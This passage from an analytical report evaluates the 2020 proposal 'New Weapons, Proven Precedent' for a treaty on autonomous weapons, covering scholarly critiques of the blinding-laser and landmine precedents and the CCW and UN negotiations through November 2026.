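"New Weapons, Proven Precedent" takes its figures on AI principles from *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Berkman Klein Center's comparison of 36 documents, by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues. About 23 of the documents (64 percent) included human control of technology, and almost 90 percent included non-discrimination and the prevention of bias. Close to half stressed human values, including dignity. The most common principle on human control was that people should be able to intervene in a system's actions.

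These figures show that others besides anti-weapons campaigners use the proposal's vocabulary, but they don't measure how many governments support the proposal. The researchers chose documents for variety and prominence, many came from bodies that cannot make treaties, and about 13 of the 36 did not include the human-control theme. The principles are also not legally binding, so a government or company could endorse them without giving up a weapon.

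The wording can even support the other side. Under the Asilomar AI Principles, which the report quotes, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". An officer who activates an autonomous weapon has arguably made that choice.

The documents are more useful for drafting. The Montreal Declaration, for example, calls for explanations to take the same form as the justification people would demand of a human making the same kind of decision. Negotiators could use this to define what an operator must understand about a weapon. They would need to require the explanation earlier, because a rejected loan applicant can use one afterwards to appeal, but an operator needs to understand the system before it fires.

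### Blinding lasers

Most of the treaties in the report responded to injuries that had already happened. The main exception is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed the use and transfer of these weapons before any army had used them in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, proposed this protocol as the model for a ban on killer robots.

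Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, answered the memorandum within weeks. She combined her own study of weapons bans with one by Sean Watts to list twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include an ineffective weapon, other means for armies to achieve the same end, a ban with a clear scope and violations that others can detect. She judged that only one of the twelve, civil society engagement, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

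The ban on blinding lasers did much better. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they had alternatives, such as devices that dazzle an enemy temporarily. They could also keep lasers for aiming and other purposes, even if these blinded someone incidentally. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the narrower version favoured by Britain and the United States prevailed. An army may therefore use a laser to kill soldiers but not one designed to blind them permanently. Crootof called this distinction "morally bizarre", though her factors explain it.

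Autonomous weapons, by contrast, were already in use and could do things people could not, such as react at superhuman speed. *Precedent for Preemption* had acknowledged that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, while blinding lasers would not have, and concluded that this made a ban more pressing. Crootof objected that this potential also makes states less willing to accept a ban.

Some supporters of a ban share part of her doubt. Sauer (2016) argued for prohibition in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* but wrote that the laser comparison "carries only so far", because autonomy matters more to militaries than lasers do and commercial research makes its dual-use problem more complex.

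The October 2020 report responds to objections of this type, though it does not name Crootof. It concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class but says the protocol still shows that states can draw a line around an emerging technology. It adds that the ban did not stop eye surgery or the military use of lasers against equipment. The chemical and biological weapons treaties likewise protect peaceful research and trade.

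These examples counter the concern that a ban would stifle civilian robotics, but they are less helpful for separating lawful from unlawful military uses of the same drone. The remote-controlled mine is a better precedent for that, although a tripwire is easier to detect than a difference in software.

Crootof's list has limits too. Armies around the world stocked anti-personnel mines and considered them effective, yet most states gave them up after campaigners changed that opinion with medical data, photographs of victims and studies that questioned the mines' military value. Her factors describe the odds of a ban, which a campaign can sometimes improve. But campaigners against autonomous weapons have no characteristic injury to photograph, because a victim's wounds may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

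### Whether autonomous weapons are a category

Crootof's 2018 article extended the criticism of the laser analogy to analogies in general. The law regulates weapons through their design and combatants through training and accountability. She observed that advocates of a ban compare autonomous systems to soldiers when they argue that robots cannot obey the law, and to weapons when they argue that states can ban them. Opponents switch analogies in the other direction, and she admitted having switched between them herself.

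She thought animals were in many ways the best comparison, because they act independently but cannot commit crimes. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under tanks but used its own diesel-engined tanks for practice, so on the battlefield the dogs sought out Soviet tanks. But international law barely covers animals as combatants, so the comparison provides no rules to borrow.

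Crootof found no precedent for how to review a weapon that learns in the field. Legal reviews assume that the weapon an army uses is the same as the one it approved. She suggested short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a ban on learning during use, at least for choosing and engaging targets.

Like her, "New Weapons, Proven Precedent" calls for new law, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that existing law contains enough models to make a treaty feasible, whereas she argues that the models fit so badly that states need new rules. The proposal partly avoids her criticism because its general obligation falls on humans and does not require anyone to classify the machine as a weapon or a soldier.

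Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer reached a related conclusion by comparing the campaign against killer robots with those against blinding lasers and landmines. According to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), a summary by Rosert's Hamburg institute, IFSH, states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category, so they should prescribe meaningful human control over the critical functions in targeting. A landmine is a kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons and operators can turn on or off. An autonomous drone may look identical to a remotely piloted one.

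The two scholars thought the campaign had copied earlier successes too closely. They accepted that concern about controllability had motivated some previous bans, but considered it a weaker legal basis than the established rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering. They also noticed that the Key Elements paper was already moving towards a positive duty of control. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to the proposed prohibitions, and the general obligation largely matches their advice.

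*Killer Instinct Lethal Autonomous Weapons in the Modern Battle Landscape*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, also favoured a treaty modelled on disarmament law but expected an outright ban to fail. It argued that armies will automate weapons gradually, so even states that want to comply will find it hard to tell legal systems from illegal ones.

### How well the earlier bans have lasted

Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that a clear ban creates a stigma that can influence armed groups and states outside the treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty is good evidence for this, since trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped and several governments that never joined changed their behaviour. But China, India, Russia and the United States belong to neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, and they are among the countries whose participation in a treaty on autonomous weapons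 would matter most.

Several countries have left earlier weapons treaties since 2025. Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and cited the threat to their security. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

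Most parties have stayed in both treaties, and Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported that states met in Laos in the autumn of 2026 to address cluster munitions. The withdrawals weaken the claim about stigma, because the governments that left had accepted the stigma for years and set it aside once they thought they might need the weapons. They do not show that the bans failed to protect civilians. Crootof's factors would predict these withdrawals, and many armed forces already expect to need autonomy. In May 2026, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic itself published a guide for campaigners, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament: Strategies for Campaigning in Challenging Times*.

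A state could also rearm faster after leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty gave each party four years to destroy its stockpile, so a state that withdraws must buy or manufacture mines again. Under the proposed treaty, states could keep drones that operate under meaningful human control. Sauer pointed out that full autonomy may eventually require only "flipping a software switch", in which case a departing state could have the prohibited weapon on the day its withdrawal took effect.

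## The proposal in the CCW and UN debates, 2020 to 2026

"New Weapons, Proven Precedent" came out when the CCW's work had nearly stalled. Delegates from 56 of the convention's 125 parties had met in September 2020, some in Geneva and others by video link because of the pandemic. Russia did not take part and later insisted that a partly remote meeting had "no official status". The dispute was one reason that November's annual meeting was postponed, and the parties did not agree on their 2021 programme until April. That left about eight months to meet the report's target of opening negotiations by the end of 2021.

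### The follow-up reports

In August 2021, Human Rights Watch and the clinic published *Areas of Alignment*, which compares governments' statements at the September 2020 meeting with each part of the proposed treaty. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those referred to "meaningful human control". At least 13 objected to the use of autonomous weapons against people. Many states also named components of control that appear in the proposal, such as predictability and limits on time and area.

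Some of this agreement is weaker than it appears. Human Rights Watch and the clinic treated a requirement of human control as "effectively equivalent" to a ban on weapons without it, but a government can endorse human control and still reject any ban, as Russia later did. They also wrote that a majority of CCW parties agreed on the need for a treaty. Fewer than half of the parties had attended, so that claim must rest partly on group statements, such as those of the Non-Aligned Movement, or on positions from earlier meetings.

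The proposal's general obligation requires human control over the use of force, but most delegations that addressed the point wanted human control over weapons systems. In *Areas of Alignment*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic still preferred their own wording but accepted that a duty to control the systems would also help.

Their next paper, *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, appeared on 1 December 2021, less than two weeks before the CCW's review conference. Human Rights Watch (2021) and the clinic dropped the vague phrase about engaging humans in "unacceptable ways" and called for a ban on autonomous weapons systems that target people. They also urged states to negotiate outside the CCW if the conference failed to agree on a mandate.

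It did fail. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the conference kept the expert group going and asked it to elaborate "possible measures", and that the group met for ten days in 2022.

*An Agenda for Action*, which Human Rights Watch and the clinic published in November 2022, addressed where states should negotiate. It used some of the older treaties that had served as models for content in the October 2020 report as precedents for leaving the CCW. Governments had negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions in independent processes, and the ban on nuclear weapons through the UN General Assembly. These precedents are stronger evidence about procedure than many of the parallels are about content, because they show that groups of states can complete treaties without several major military powers.

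*A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025) gave another reason to look beyond the CCW, which deals only with armed conflict. A CCW protocol could therefore ban armies from using a weapon but leave police free to use it. Human Rights Watch and the clinic examined policing and border control as well as war, and added the rights to privacy and peaceful assembly to their earlier concerns.

### Whether existing law is enough

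In 2021 India, Russia and the United States, among the governments most opposed to a treaty, maintained that the existing laws of war were sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia still saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said that human control helped to ensure compliance with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia also expected the weapons to have humanitarian advantages, which would count against a ban if they proved real.

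The United States was more flexible at that meeting. Its delegate praised the experts' work on human judgment and proposed a multi-year mandate to clarify how existing rules apply, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security situations. China's position has been less clear. In 2020 it called for a binding instrument containing regulations and suggested the blinding lasers protocol as a model, but in 2021 it took no clear position on whether existing law was adequate. In September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

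In *Crunch Time*, Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that the disagreement itself showed the need for new law. If governments read the same rules differently, one army may deploy a weapon that another considers illegal. The paper added that some states had also called existing law adequate for cluster munitions before others agreed to ban them.

This is a good argument for clarifying the law, but the clarification does not have to be binding. Portugal had proposed a compendium of the relevant law, similar to the Montreux Document on private military companies, and several opponents of a treaty took up the idea. Austria objected that academics and civil society had already done that work. A compendium would also be little use where governments disagree about what the law requires, because someone would have to choose which interpretation to include.

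The paper's better reply is that existing law is incomplete. Brazil, Chile and Mexico observed in 2021 that it does not contain the concept of meaningful human control. Reading the old rules more closely would not add that concept or extend the laws of war to policing. But a government that rejects the argument from dignity, and is content to leave policing to human rights law, may see no gap.

### The ICRC position and the experts' text

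In May 2021, the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. Human Rights Watch and the clinic described this framework as similar to the Campaign's, and the ICRC and the Campaign do want to ban much the same weapons.

The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. To explain why, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has returned to civilian use. The October 2020 report lists limits on target types as one component of control but does not include this restriction, so under its proposal negotiators could allow a drone to attack requisitioned lorries as well as tanks.

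In 2023, governments asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

| Element | October 2020 report | ICRC | GGE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that select and engage targets from sensor data | Similar | Systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without human intervention |
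| Human control | A general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | Detailed measures for human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law |
| Weapons beyond control | Ban on development, production and use | Ban on unpredictable systems | The July draft prohibited use if effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires |
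| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No ban in the July draft |
| Other systems | Positive obligations to keep control | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Legal reviews, risk reduction and accountability measures |
| Legal form | Treaty | Treaty | Undecided |

The definition, one of the group's main achievements, is fairly broad. In a statement before the adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. One exception could matter in practice. The chair distinguished a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen from a class of objects from which the system chooses. The definition would therefore seem to exclude a loitering munition sent after a particular tank column but include the same munition sent to find any tanks in the area. The October 2020 proposal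 would probably cover both, because sensors would still pick the individual tank.

The prohibition in the July draft was narrower than the proposed ban on weapons without meaningful human control. It prohibited the use of a weapon if commanders could not anticipate and limit its effects, so a system that worked predictably with nobody supervising it could be allowed. The ICRC linked this rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, and Türkiye stated just before the adoption that it understood the text's mandatory wording to reflect obligations states already had.

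Human Rights Watch and the clinic treat control as a duty in its own right, while in the experts' text it is a means of complying with the laws of war. A government could therefore argue that it needs only as much control as compliance demands. Italy noted that humans may exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Türkiye denied that control has to be constant and direct. The experts also dropped the adjective "meaningful". A December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". UNODA lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

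IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document and removed several safeguards on the last day. They cut a requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, two of the technological components in the 2020 proposal. They also cut a reference to ethical considerations and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua article on the same investigation, notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. The United States therefore does not always object to the content of an international rule it resists, although the directive was itself under revision.

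Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. The Key Elements paper had proposed a rule on this in 2019. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

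The largest difference concerns weapons that target people. In August the ICRC asked the experts to add a ban on these weapons because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk serious violations against civilians or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog in December, contains a call to "revisit" the ban, which suggests that the final report had left it out.

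### Evidence of influence

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the clearest documented use of the proposal, having adopted its elements before the report appeared in October 2020. Outside the coalition, the evidence that the proposal was used consists mostly of similarities to it.

The government statements in *Areas of Alignment* date from September 2020, a month before *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* was published, so the report cannot have inspired them. The Key Elements paper, available since November 2019, might have, but many of the governments had held their views for longer. Thirty had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

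By 2021, several groups of states had proposed combining bans with regulations. The Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement had done so in 2020. Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, wanted a protocol prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, anti-personnel systems and systems that were insufficiently predictable or explainable. Brazil, Chile and Mexico proposed their own list of prohibitions. These governments talked to campaigners and to each other, so it is not possible to tell from similar wording alone who borrowed from whom.

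The ICRC's proposed ban from August 2026 is a more telling case. It would cover systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover systems whose "target profile" represents people. Article 36 had defined that term in 2019, and the Campaign had used it since. "New Weapons, Proven Precedent" recommended this kind of adaptation, and the ICRC's proposal shows that the method can produce usable treaty language. But the ICRC's footnotes cite UN documents and its own publications, and its lawyers would have known the Mine Ban Treaty without the paper.

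The same caution applies to the general idea of using precedents. China suggested the blinding lasers model before the report came out, and the GGE's 2023 mandate required it to take account of the CCW's existing protocols. Human Rights Watch had promoted the laser precedent since 2015, so its longer campaign may have had some effect even where the 2020 report had none.

### The General Assembly votes and the November 2026 outcome

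The General Assembly, which decides by vote, has shown broad concern about autonomous weapons. It adopted its first resolution on them, 78/241, in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Resolution 79/62 followed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

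Those figures overstate support for a treaty, because a state can vote for more discussion and still oppose binding rules. Campaigners' counts are lower. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the rise in states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership. Midway through the November review conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). None of these counts measures support for the specific bans in the 2020 proposal.

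Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The meeting ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, Reuters, 2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open the legal status of any future measures.

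In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, Løvold (2026) follows the drafts through the last hours of bargaining. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. That reference would have put the 2020 proposal's two-part structure into the group's instructions. The experts may still choose that structure, but any state can block it.

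Conference chair Julien Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement, and the successive mandates show some movement. In 2021 governments asked the experts for "possible measures", in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself. Critics saw the deal as two more years of talking while armies develop the weapons. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to act outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch and the clinic had recommended since 2021.

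However, states that support a treaty do not necessarily support negotiating it in another forum. In September South Africa had asked for a clear negotiating mandate but, in the same statement, warned against moving the discussions outside the convention because it feared that parallel processes would deepen the divisions among states.
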